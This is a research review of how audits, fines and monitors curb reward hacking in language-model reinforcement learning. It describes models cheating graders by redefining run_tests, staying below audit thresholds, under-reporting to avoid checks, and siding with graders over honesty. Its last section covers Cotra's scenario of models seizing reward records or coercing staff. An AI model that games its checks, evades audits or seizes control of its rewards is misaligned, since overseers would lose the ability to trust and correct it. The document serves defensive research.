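Wang and colleagues held p·F at 1 in their main comparison. They chose this value after short trial runs, in which it closed 44% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on the gold reward alone, compared with 17% for a value of 0.1 and 20% for 0.3.

With p·F at 1, the average reward for any answer with rent above the tolerance simplifies to z_g + τ − p·ρ. When p is small, this is almost the gold reward plus a constant. On average, then, auditing 2% of answers with a multiplier of 50 should rank these answers nearly as well as scoring every one of them with the gold reward. Take an answer with a proxy reward of 2.0, a gold reward of 1.3 and, for illustration, a tolerance of 0.2:

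| Audit rate | Multiplier F | Reward without an audit | Reward after an audit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 2.0 | −23.7 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.0 | −8.7 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 1.36 |

### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Wang and colleagues ran the audits only on the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy, with three runs for each condition except the last:

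| Training | Share of answers audited | Multiplier F | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 0.666 | 1.67 | 41% |
| Clawback without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 1.73 | 37% |
| Rare audits, large fines | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 20% |
| Middle | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 21% |
| Frequent audits, small fines | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 11% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 1.67 | 5% |
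| Gold reward for every answer (two runs) | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | 2.24 | −26% |

The last capture index is negative because the gold reward rose by more than the proxy reward.

Across the three conditions with p·F at 1, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that an interval entirely above zero would favour frequent audits, while one entirely within 0.03 of zero would fit Becker's argument that only the product of probability and punishment matters. The slope was almost the same for each judge separately.

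Rare audits with large fines removed much of the gaming but did little to improve the answers. They achieved about 7% of the win-rate improvement that came from using the gold reward for every answer, compared with 47% for the middle condition. They also halved the capture index, but the gold reward hardly changed, so the index fell mainly because the policy received less proxy reward.

It is less clear where between 2% and 20% the benefit arises. According to the judges, nearly all of it came between 2% and 5%, but the gold reward didn't change over that range and rose only between 5% and 20%. Results at 5% also varied more between runs than those at 2% or 20%, so the trend from 2% to 20% is more trustworthy than the change from 2% to 5% or from 5% to 20%.

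The conditions also differ in their average clawback, even though the average fine is held constant. The term p·ρ is ten times larger at a 20% audit rate than at 2%, and each audit also gives the policy more information about true quality. In Becker's model, punishment includes everything the offender loses, so punishment under frequent audits was slightly harsher as well as more certain.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried clawback without a fine at an audit rate of 5%. The win rate rose by only 0.014 compared with no audits, while the same audits with a fine raised it by 0.043. Fines account for about two thirds of the improvement at that rate. They did not test clawback alone at 20%, where it would matter most. But raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% adds little clawback, so clawback probably explains little of the rise that the judges saw between those rates.

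Clawback alone is weak here, as the deterrence condition implies. At a 5% audit rate, it removes an average of 0.035 from an answer's rent of 0.7, leaving 0.665.

The policies and proxies had only one to two billion parameters and worked only in English. Wang and colleagues found similar gaming in public models with seven and eight billion parameters, but did not test audits on them. Three runs with one pairing of policy and proxy are also weak evidence for a general rule about audit rates.

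### A few fined answers can dominate an update

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to noise in the training signal. Each update uses eight rollouts for each of 64 prompts and compares every rollout with the average of the other seven. The lowest advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with frequent audits and −28.7 with rare ones, so a few fined answers could outweigh the rest of an update.

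Fining one rollout raises the advantages of the others for the same prompt. In the earlier example, suppose all eight rollouts are equally gamed, each with a proxy reward of 2.0, and only one is audited. With a multiplier of 50, the audited rollout scores −23.7 and has an advantage of −25.7. The other seven each get an advantage of 3.7, so the update strongly reinforces seven gamed answers because they were not audited. With a multiplier of 5, the fined rollout has an advantage of −3.2 and the others each have 0.5.

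At an audit rate of 2%, about 85% of the groups contain no audit and train on the proxy reward alone, compared with 17% at a rate of 20%.

All this would average out if the policy stayed the same while the evidence accumulated. For an answer whose rent exceeds the tolerance by x, the fine averages x when p·F is 1, and its standard deviation is

x × √((1 − p) / p).

The standard deviation of the fine is 7 times its average at an audit rate of 2%, 4.4 times at 5% and 2 times at 20%. A trainer would need about 12 times as many rollouts at 2% as at 20% to estimate the average fine equally well. But the policy changes after every update, so a few unlucky draws can push it in the wrong direction before later draws correct it. Larger batches or smaller updates might narrow the gap between rare and frequent audits, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

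Some training methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, a step that Wang and colleagues left out. This would prevent the extreme values but also cancel most of the fine. If seven of eight rollouts score the same and one scores less, the low one always gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, whether it is 3 points behind or 300. The step therefore caps penalties much as limited liability does for people, so a trainer using such a method could hardly make up for rare audits with larger fines.

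### Certainty and severity for people

In Becker's model, making punishment more certain deters offenders more than making it harsher only if they like risk, and deters them less if they dislike it. The policy is risk neutral, so a taste for risk cannot explain the chat experiment's result. But unlike Becker's offender, who knows the odds and the penalty, the policy has to learn about both from a noisy sample of its own answers.

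Studies of people disagree about whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from studies of real crime that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending did not drop noticeably at 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. Californians who faced a very long sentence for a third serious offence were arrested about 20% less often than comparable offenders who did not, but the prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found in laboratory experiments that raising the penalty deterred more than an equivalent rise in its probability.

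Nagin's explanations do not apply to a chat model. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, reputation and work whatever the sentence, so a large part of the punishment depends only on getting caught. Adding years to an already long sentence also seems to deter very little. The model has no reputation to lose, and each extra point of fine lowers its reward by the same amount. Certainty of punishment deterred more than severity in both the chat experiment and the studies of real crime, but this is weak support for a law of deterrence that covers both.

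### Targeted audits that cost more than planned

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing any answer whose scores from the Qwen and Llama proxies differed by more than a set threshold. A large gap is suspicious because the two proxies reward different tricks, so an answer that exploits one may score poorly on the other.

The threshold was set to catch 5% of answers from the model before reinforcement learning. As training changed the policy, the proxies disagreed more often, and the rule triggered audits of 8.2% of answers over the run, almost two thirds more than planned. With random audits, the number of audits is predictable because the rate doesn't depend on what the policy writes.

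Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.0026 per thousand audits, and random audits at the 5% rate raised it by 0.0028. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two are equally efficient. This comparison somewhat favours random audits, because their benefit grew slowly beyond 5% and was only about 0.0008 per thousand at a 20% rate. Interpolating between the random conditions gives a win rate of about 0.711 at an 8.2% audit rate, compared with 0.731 for targeted audits. However, the targeted rule audited more often while keeping the multiplier of 20, so it also imposed heavier fines on average. Targeted audits beat random audits at the planned 5% rate by 0.023, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.053, so the difference could be due to chance.

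Two remedies without audits did worse than using the proxy unchanged. A penalty for length cut answers to about 150 tokens and the win rate to 0.604. Rewarding each answer with the lower of its two proxy scores gave a win rate of 0.614 and answers of more than 700 tokens. Disagreement between proxies was useful for deciding what to check, but the lower score was a poor reward.

### Staying just below the threshold

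When scrutiny increases at a fixed threshold, an agent can avoid the increase by staying below it. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examines a special unit of the Spanish tax authority that monitors companies that report revenue above €6 million. Tax rates don't change at that threshold, but companies above it face more auditors per taxpayer. Unusually many companies reported revenue just below €6 million.

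Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of companies at each revenue level, leaving out the region near the threshold, and count how many more companies that region contains than the curve implies. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that companies near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. Those that bunched reduced it by €276,000 to €520,000. Patterns in reported wages and materials suggest that they were concealing revenue and not just producing less.

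Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the disagreement scores of their rollouts. Just below the audit threshold, they found 3.7% more rollouts than expected from the smooth curve. With random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has an interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it is weak evidence that the policy had learned to avoid audits. Any avoidance was also small, since the share of answers above the threshold rose during training.

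Such bunching could occur even if the policy had no information about the threshold. Training makes gamed answers just below the threshold more likely because only those above it are fined.

An agent can avoid audits even more easily when they depend on its own report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. An auditor can check a part by replacing it several times and measuring the share of replacements that change the answer. The model loses the square of the difference between its report and that share. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid scrutiny by reporting that no part is important.

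Suppose two parts each change the answer half the time, and the auditor has the budget to audit one of them with three replacements. An honest model loses 0.083 on average because three replacements give a noisy measurement, while a model that reports zero for both parts is never checked and loses nothing. If the auditor chooses some audits without regard to the report, the model loses 0.333 on average each time a false zero is audited. An honest model then loses less than one that reports zero for both parts when more than a quarter of the audits are chosen this way. With ten replacements per audit, the measurements are more accurate and this threshold falls to 9%.

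When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models the payoffs, the models almost always under-reported if audits depended on their reports, and reported truthfully if audits were independent of them. These models could work out the best choice from the stated payoffs, whereas the policy in the chat experiment could learn only from its rewards.

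## Which answers to audit, and how much reward to take back

Unlike the everyday requests in the chat experiment, many programming and arithmetic problems have answers that a computer can test. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a trainer rewards every answer that passes. A training run may need to test tens of thousands of answers, so the test has to use little compute, and such tests accept some wrong answers. A stronger check often exists, such as a longer set of tests, but running it on every answer would take too much compute.

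*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of allocating a limited number of strong checks, using two tasks in which models learn to cheat a weaker test. The first task consists of programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, in a version taken from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The grader calls a function named run_tests, and if the model's program defines its own function with that name, the grader runs it instead of the real tests. In the second task, Countdown-Code, by Khalifa and colleagues, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It can pass the test by writing a different target into its solution file. The strong check runs the real tests for LeetCode, and for Countdown-Code it compares the solution with the original numbers and target.

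### Why the cheap test's records are not enough

Moya and colleagues show that gaming cannot be detected from a quick test's records. They also prove that no method using only those records is guaranteed to reduce gaming without losing correct answers.

Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways, A and B, and the test accepts both. One is correct and the other is a trick, but the test records are the same whichever one is the trick. Any method that relies only on those records therefore makes the same change to the model in either case. If that change makes B rarer, it reduces gaming when B is the trick, but it reduces correct answers when A is the trick. Knowing that one of the two must be a trick doesn't help, because the records don't show which.

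The proof also covers common precautions, such as keeping the model close to its starting point, which limits how far gaming can spread but holds back correct answers just as readily. A precaution may still work on a particular task, and outside knowledge can rule out one of the two cases. For example, anyone who reads a program that replaces its own tests has good reason to suspect it.

### A correction based on audits

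Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits. They use the gamed answers that the audits find to estimate which direction of change in the model's parameters would increase gaming fastest, and during training they push the parameters the opposite way.

On its own, this push can also make correct answers rarer, because correct and gamed answers share features, such as the format the test accepts. The method therefore first removes the part of the push that would change how many answers the test accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or gamed, so if their total stays the same, any reduction in gamed answers comes with an equal increase in correct ones. This holds exactly only for very small updates. When the audits cover only some accepted answers, each gamed answer they find counts for more, for example four times as much at an audit rate of 25%.

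They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, but the test checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of the answers were correct. After 20 rounds without audits, the test accepted 99.4% of the answers but only 2.2% were correct. With audits, the share of correct answers was:

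| Audit rate | Full method | Simple push away from gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The lowest audit rate required about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 when every accepted answer was audited. The differences between the rates are small compared with the variation between runs, so the dip at 50% is probably noise. The full method improved faster than the simple push but did not end up better. With full auditing, 85% of its answers were correct after five rounds, compared with 66% for the simple push.

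The task had only one obvious trick, and the correction was at least as large as the ordinary update in every round. Li and colleagues had less success with an adapted version on Countdown-Code. Gaming rose from 25% of answers to 65% with the full method, and ended at 15% with the simple push. This is not a fair test of the original method, which had to be changed because it wrecked the larger model within one step. But it shows a weakness of the approach, because the correction has to outweigh the reward that the quick test gives gamed answers at every step.

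### How much to take back

Li and colleagues instead change the reward of each gamed answer that an audit catches. How much they need to take back depends on the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is the common method described earlier, which compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation:

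advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Let a be the reward for passing the cheap test and b the reward for failing it. On LeetCode, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, which a program earns just for being valid code. Suppose the model answers a hard problem 16 times. Four answers pass by a trick and twelve fail. If an audit catches all four, the effect depends on the reward they are left with:

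| Reward for each gamed answer | Group average | Gamed answers, relative to average | Failed answers, relative to average | Advantage of gamed answers after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 | +1.68 |
| 2.0 | 0.875 | +1.125 | −0.375 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 (b) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 | −1.68 |

A plain clawback cuts the reward for the gamed answers to b. All 16 answers then have the same reward, so the group has no effect on the model and neither reinforces nor discourages the trick. Cutting the reward to 2b − a adds a fine as large as the original gain. This makes the gamed answers less likely by as much as the original reward would have made them more likely.

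Clawback can fail under GRPO even when audits catch everything. By the deterrence condition it should be enough, because gaming then earns nothing and honest work is sometimes rewarded, but GRPO compares an answer only with the others in its group. If none of them solved the problem, a gamed answer that has lost its reward is no worse than the rest. Clawback does work when some answers in the group are correct. If four of the twelve failed answers had been correct, cutting the reward for the gamed ones to 0.5 would have put them 0.75 below the average.

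Dividing by the standard deviation makes a partial reduction useless in the all-gamed group. A reward of 2.0 halves both the gamed answers' distance above the average and the spread within the group, so their advantage is still 1.68. By the same arithmetic, any reward below 0.5 gives the full −1.68, and a penalized reward of −0.25 also stopped gaming in the only run that used it. The exact value of 2b − a matters only in versions of GRPO without this division.

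Other training methods can use partial reductions. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an auditor to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine, and reduce the reward as that probability falls. After training with the auditor, Llama-3.1-8B gamed 18% of programming tasks, compared with 57% after training without it and 4% before reinforcement learning. They used PPO, which normally compares an answer's reward with a learned prediction of that reward instead of with the rewards of other answers in a group. A reduced reward can then fall below the prediction and discourage the answer, even if every other answer to the prompt was gamed too.

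Li and colleagues tested clawback on LeetCode by auditing every passing answer. In the last ten of 40 updates, clawback alone left 1%, 8% and 21% of answers gamed in three runs. With a reward of 2b − a, no gamed answers remained in any run.

### Where a trick gains most

When only some answers can be audited, the trainer also has to choose which ones. An uncaught trick gains most when few other answers in its group pass, because it then stands far above the average. If all 16 answers pass, they all have the same reward and none of them is reinforced. In a group of K answers, of which k pass and the rest get b, each pass has an advantage of

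√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k)).

In a group of 16, each passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 when one answer passes, 1.68 when four pass and 0.56 when twelve pass. If all the passes are gamed, auditing the whole group reverses these advantages and takes one strong check per pass, so each check reverses nearly seven times as much advantage when one answer passes as when twelve do.

The rule that Li and colleagues propose sorts the groups by their number of passes and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Suppose a batch has five groups with 30 passes between them, all gamed, and the trainer can afford ten checks:

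| Passes in group | Advantage of each | Total push towards gaming | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.44 | 7.2 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.85 | 7.7 | With probability 2/9 |
| 13 | 0.47 | 6.0 | No |

The first three groups use eight checks. The fourth needs nine, so the trainer audits it with probability 2/9, which uses the remaining two checks on average. These audits reverse about 60% of the total push, which outweighs the other 40%, so the batch as a whole makes gaming less likely.

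Auditing a random third of the passes would reverse only about a third of the push toward gaming, so the batch would still reinforce it. To prevent that with this penalty, the trainer would have to audit more than half of the passes. Real batches also contain correct answers, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

Li and colleagues prove that their rule minimizes the total advantage of gamed answers among methods that audit whole groups, choose those groups only by their number of passes and give every caught answer the same reward. The proof requires that a check achieve no more in a group with more passes than in one with fewer. That would fail if, for example, the groups with few passes were mostly correct and those with many passes mostly gamed. In samples of answers from both tasks, the rule was the best of these methods in 123 of 144 cases and very close to the best in the others.

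### Results on two tasks

For LeetCode, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, starting from a point at which it already gamed 24% of its answers. They trained it for another 40 updates, each with 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and audited a third of the passes. Caught answers got 2b − a in every condition. There were three runs of each, except for the one without audits:

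| Audits | Gamed answers in the last ten updates | Strong checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

In the chat experiment, random audits eventually worked as well as the same number of targeted ones, but here the choice of what to audit determined whether gaming disappeared or spread. The rule that eliminated gaming also needed only about half as many audits, because it audited the same share of passes and there were fewer passes once the gaming had stopped.

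On problems not seen in training, models trained with random-order audits gamed 49% to 62% of their answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for models trained under the rule. Both groups got about the same share of answers right, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the gaming. Their accuracy was similar because the models trained with random-order audits defined their own tests in almost every program, whether or not they could solve the problem. On the easiest third of the problems, 99% of these models' programs defined their own tests, but only 2% counted as gamed, because nearly all the others would have passed the real tests. On the hardest third, 32% counted as gamed.

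The Countdown-Code experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, and audits covered 28% of the passes. In a single run of each order, gaming ended at 0.1% with groups ordered by the rule and 50% with groups in random order, although the rule used fewer checks (1,403 against 2,368). This time the rule also improved accuracy on new problems, by 5.3 percentage points. Over three runs, accuracy under the rule was within about two percentage points of accuracy with every pass audited, which took about 5,000 checks per run.

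Auditing the groups with the fewest passes didn't help when the penalty was too light. In single LeetCode runs that cut the reward of caught answers to b, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left gaming at 46%, compared with 42% for eight random groups. Cutting the reward to 2b − a instead, while still auditing the eight lowest groups, brought gaming down to 0.04%. Under the lighter penalty, gaming spread to problems on which most answers passed. Groups with at least 12 passes came to contain over 80% of the gamed answers, so the groups with the fewest passes were no longer a good place to look.

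Audits also need a minimum budget. Auditing 20% of the passes was enough in both LeetCode runs with that budget, but at 10%, gaming was at 40% and 45% when the runs ended. In the example with 30 passes, a 10% budget would cover only the two smallest groups and reverse 30% of the push. A penalty of −11.5 at this budget kept gaming down for about 15 updates before gaming returned. A heavier penalty adds little because dividing by the standard deviation caps its effect. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division stopped gaming in the one run that used this method, which took 456 checks.

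Better targeting might reduce the number of checks further. On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues also tried choosing groups with the help of the true verdicts, which a real trainer would not have. This method matched the rule's results using 648 checks, fewer than half as many as the rule used.

They also tested how well a run's starting point predicts its outcome. Using a sample of about 1,000 problems, they calculated whether the type of audit would at first push the model, on balance, towards gaming or away from it. The direction of this push matched the outcome in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded predictions for 16 of these runs before they started, and 13 were right. But the size of the push was a poor guide to the outcome. A more flexible rule, which could audit part of a group, looked better in this calculation but left more gaming after training. The proof about the best rule covers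 a single update, so it does not guarantee the best result after many.

### Right on average, but too noisy

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for checking only a sample, which is to divide by the probability of being checked. When Medicare's auditors extrapolate from a sample of a hospital's bills, they do much the same. In training, the trainer audits each pass with probability p and takes back 1/p times as much from those it catches. If the aim is a reward of c for gamed answers, a caught answer gets

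a + (c − a) / p.

On Countdown-Code, a is 1.2, b is 0.2 and 2b − a is −0.8. With an audit rate of 28%, a gamed answer gets 1.2 − 2.0 / 0.28 = −5.94 if it is caught and keeps 1.2 if it isn't, so its average reward is 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8. This is the same average reward it would get if the trainer audited every answer, so the correction is unbiased. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update is also the same as with full auditing.

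This correction reduced gaming on Countdown-Code to less than 1% by the end of all three runs. But the models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the fewest-passes-first rule. In two of the runs, accuracy was about 52% with the rule, compared with 41% and 45% with the unbiased correction. The two methods used about the same number of checks.

A second unbiased method audits whole groups at random and scales up the change in their advantages after the division. It scored 8 to 11.5 points below the rule on Countdown-Code, but about the same as the rule on LeetCode. Both methods are meant to match the result of a full audit on average. The full audit stayed within about two points of the rule, so the average update was fine and the harm must have come from the randomness around it. With an audit rate of 28%, the standard deviation of the amount taken back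 is 1.6 times its average. When Li and colleagues changed the second method to audit groups with few passes more often, it regained 6.8 points in a single run. They have not worked out which part of the randomness causes the harm.

Large corrections to single answers work even less well if the method then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are gamed and an audit catches one. That answer's reward of −5.94 lowers the group's average and widens the spread. After the division, the caught answer has an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught gamed answers each get +0.59 and the honest failures only +0.17. Training therefore still favours three of the four gamed answers over an honest failure. With this version, gaming ended at 19%. Auditing whole groups avoids the problem, because no uncaught gamed answer can benefit from a penalty on another answer in its group.

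### What to do with a flagged answer

Often there is no strong check that can say for certain whether an answer was gamed. Trainers can instead use a monitor that estimates how suspicious each answer looks. Wong and colleagues tested two kinds on the LeetCode task. One was a larger language model that judged the answers, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that uses the trained model's internal activity. They compared three ways to treat a suspicious answer:

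- subtract a fixed penalty if the monitor's score is above a threshold;
- subtract a penalty that grows with the score;
- drop the answer, so that it has no influence on the update.

With the standard fixed penalty of 3, a flagged answer that passed the test has a final reward of 0.5, the same as b. Doubling the penalty lowers this to −2.5, or 2b − a. Half the standard penalty did not stop gaming, which is consistent with the table for the all-gamed group. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed gaming better, but they also increased the incentive to learn answers that the monitor misjudges. In the most severe setting, where the penalty was doubled and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

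Dropping flagged answers was useful with probes because it kept the model from learning to disguise its internal activity, although some runs still gamed the test with answers the probe had never been able to recognise. It brought no benefit with judges. Within a group, dropping resembles clawback. If the trainer drops the four gamed answers in the earlier example, the other twelve have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them.

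Easier problems also reduced gaming. Without a monitor, every run ended up gaming the test on the standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set. Wong and colleagues suggest that getting more answers right gives the model another way to earn reward. This fits how GRPO compares answers, since a trick gains less when correct answers in the same group raise the average.

### If the strong check makes mistakes

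The results of Li and colleagues depend on a strong check that is reliable and whose errors do not depend on what the model does. Both of their tasks have such a check, and they could have run it on every answer, so the limited budget was artificial. They have not tested a check that is imperfect or needs too many resources to run on every answer. They also trained for only 40 updates, starting after gaming had begun, so gaming might return in a longer run.

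The kind of error a monitor makes matters as much as the number of errors. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because they follow no pattern. Under the 90% accurate simulated monitor, a gamed answer earned 0.8 on average after penalties, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. A real monitor repeatedly misses certain kinds of answer, and training makes those answers more common. A strong check that missed similar kinds of answer would push the model towards them.

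A trainer can look for such weaknesses before relying on a check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built tasks whose true reward they could calculate exactly. They weakened the check in seven ways, such as making it look only at the outcome or replacing it with a language model, and trained a model against each version. They could predict how training would go wrong by looking at the check's errors and a short trial run.

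False positives would be especially harmful under the fewest-passes-first rule. On a very hard problem, the only pass among 16 answers may be a rare correct solution, and the rule audits that group first. If the strong check wrongly rejects the solution, its advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75, and training discourages the answer the model could have learned the most from.

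## Revising an AI's reward long after the work was done

In the LeetCode and Countdown-Code experiments, the result of the strong check arrived before the model's next update. With real work, the result often arrives much later. A program may not fail until its third month of use, and by then thousands of further updates may have changed the model that wrote it.

Developers can act on a late verdict by editing the recorded reward and training the model on it again. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model, called Alex, on many kinds of task. If staff discover that an action they rewarded was bad, they change its reward to a large negative number, which claws back the original reward and adds a penalty.

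A broader version, from the discussion under the essay, covers good work as well as bad. The trainer gives each piece of work a best-guess reward at once and keeps revising it as more information comes in. An hour spent planning a product launch might earn 0.7 that day and 0.9 a month later, when sales are strong. If customers discover after a year that the advertising was false, the reward might drop to −1.

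Under this scheme, every piece of work always has a usable reward, so training never has to wait. The revised rewards reflect results that appear months later, so they favour models that plan well over long periods. For this reason, one participant expected companies to adopt the practice by default.

### What a model gains by stopping the edits

Cotra worries that Alex would learn to avoid bad actions only when humans could plausibly find out and punish them later. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra describes this as a shift from trying to maximise the reward first given to trying to maximise the reward on record after all revisions.

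The deterrence condition shows why this could be dangerous. Suppose a gamed piece of work earns 1 at first, and later reviewers have a 70% chance of discovering the gaming, in which case they take back the reward and impose a fine of 1. Gaming then earns 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4 on average, so the edits deter it. But a model that could stop the reviewers from changing the record would keep the full 1, a gain of 1.4. In general, the gain from stopping the edits is p·d·(R + F), which is also the expected penalty for gaming. Better detection and heavier fines therefore make gaming less attractive but control of the record more valuable.

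This hardly matters for most models, because they have no way to control the record. Cotra is concerned with models that could eventually control it by seizing the computers that store the rewards or coercing the people who enter them. Nobody could punish a takeover that succeeded. If staff caught a failed attempt and gave it a large negative reward, they might just select for models that wait until success is more likely.

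The argument also applies to a model whose ultimate goal is something other than reward. Such a model could still seek a high final reward, because developers would then be more likely to build future models like it.

A commenter added that revising rewards with no time limit removes a natural safeguard. A model that cares only about its reward for a one-hour task has little reason to plan beyond that hour. If the company can revise the reward years later, the model has a reason to care about who will be in charge then.

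### Whether models care about reward at all

Several commenters questioned whether training a model on rewards makes it care about rewards. The model may instead come to value something that was correlated with reward during training, such as not hurting people. Such a model would have no reason to edit its recorded reward. One commenter compared it to neuroscientists, who know that stimulating certain parts of the brain is rewarding but don't stimulate their own.

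The reply in the discussion was that the argument is about behaviour, whatever the motive. Once a model can work out which actions would earn the most reward, training favours working this out whenever it raises the score. Many different motives could lead a model to do this.

Another commenter thought this pressure would be weak, because a model can already earn high rewards by doing what people want. Simple aims like "don't do things that people will dislike in retrospect" almost never conflict with reward, so they should form early in training and remain a large part of what the model values. The response was that small conflicts are common, since on nearly every complex task a model can score slightly higher by flattering its evaluators or playing down a flaw.

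The commenter who doubted that models would value reward itself accepted that training on late verdicts would make them care about more distant outcomes. But a model could still care about people's happiness over a longer period, which would give it no particular reason to tamper with its records, though it might pursue a distorted idea of happiness.

### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested part of this dispute on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves just like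 one that follows the developer's wishes.

Højmark and colleagues therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

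| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader was enough to reverse its usual choice, so it can't have been strongly committed to either honesty or finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about programming style, such as the choice of quotation mark. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase varied by task. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, so the late checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

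Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results count against the view that models simply absorb the values that reward tracks, at least for models without safety training. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of Cotra's scenario. The experiments did not involve rewards that someone might edit months later, and they did not test whether a model would try to control its grader. The method also cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

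### Taking back a reward after the weights have changed

Training uses a reward to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and keeps no separate balance. The model therefore can't return a reward the way an executive can return $1 million owed under Rule 10D-1. Editing the recorded reward has no effect on the model until the trainer changes the weights again.

The cheapest method is a new update on the old rollout, this time with a negative advantage. It may reverse much less than it seems to. Take a very simple policy that chooses between a trick and honest work. A single weight θ sets the probability of the trick, which is

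π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

With a step size of 1, an update on a rollout that used the trick changes θ by the advantage times (1 − π). Suppose the trick has a probability of 10% when it first earns an advantage of 1. The update adds 0.9 to θ and raises the probability to 21%. Further rewards raise it to 90% before anyone discovers the problem. If the trainer then goes back to the first rollout and gives it an advantage of −1, θ falls by only 0.1, and the trick's probability drops from 90% to 89%.

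A standard correction for using old rollouts is to multiply the update by the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so θ falls by the full 0.9 and the trick's probability drops to 79%. The trainer also has to correct the later rollouts in which the trick earned a reward, since the first reward made those more common.

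The ratio can become very large or very small for long answers, because it multiplies the changes in the probability of every token. If each of 1,000 tokens is now 1% less likely than when the model wrote the answer, the ratio is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If each is 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. Most old rollouts then have almost no effect on the update and a few dominate it, as rare large fines did in the chat experiment. Without the ratio, the trainer may discourage text that the model no longer writes, which can also affect good answers that share features with it.

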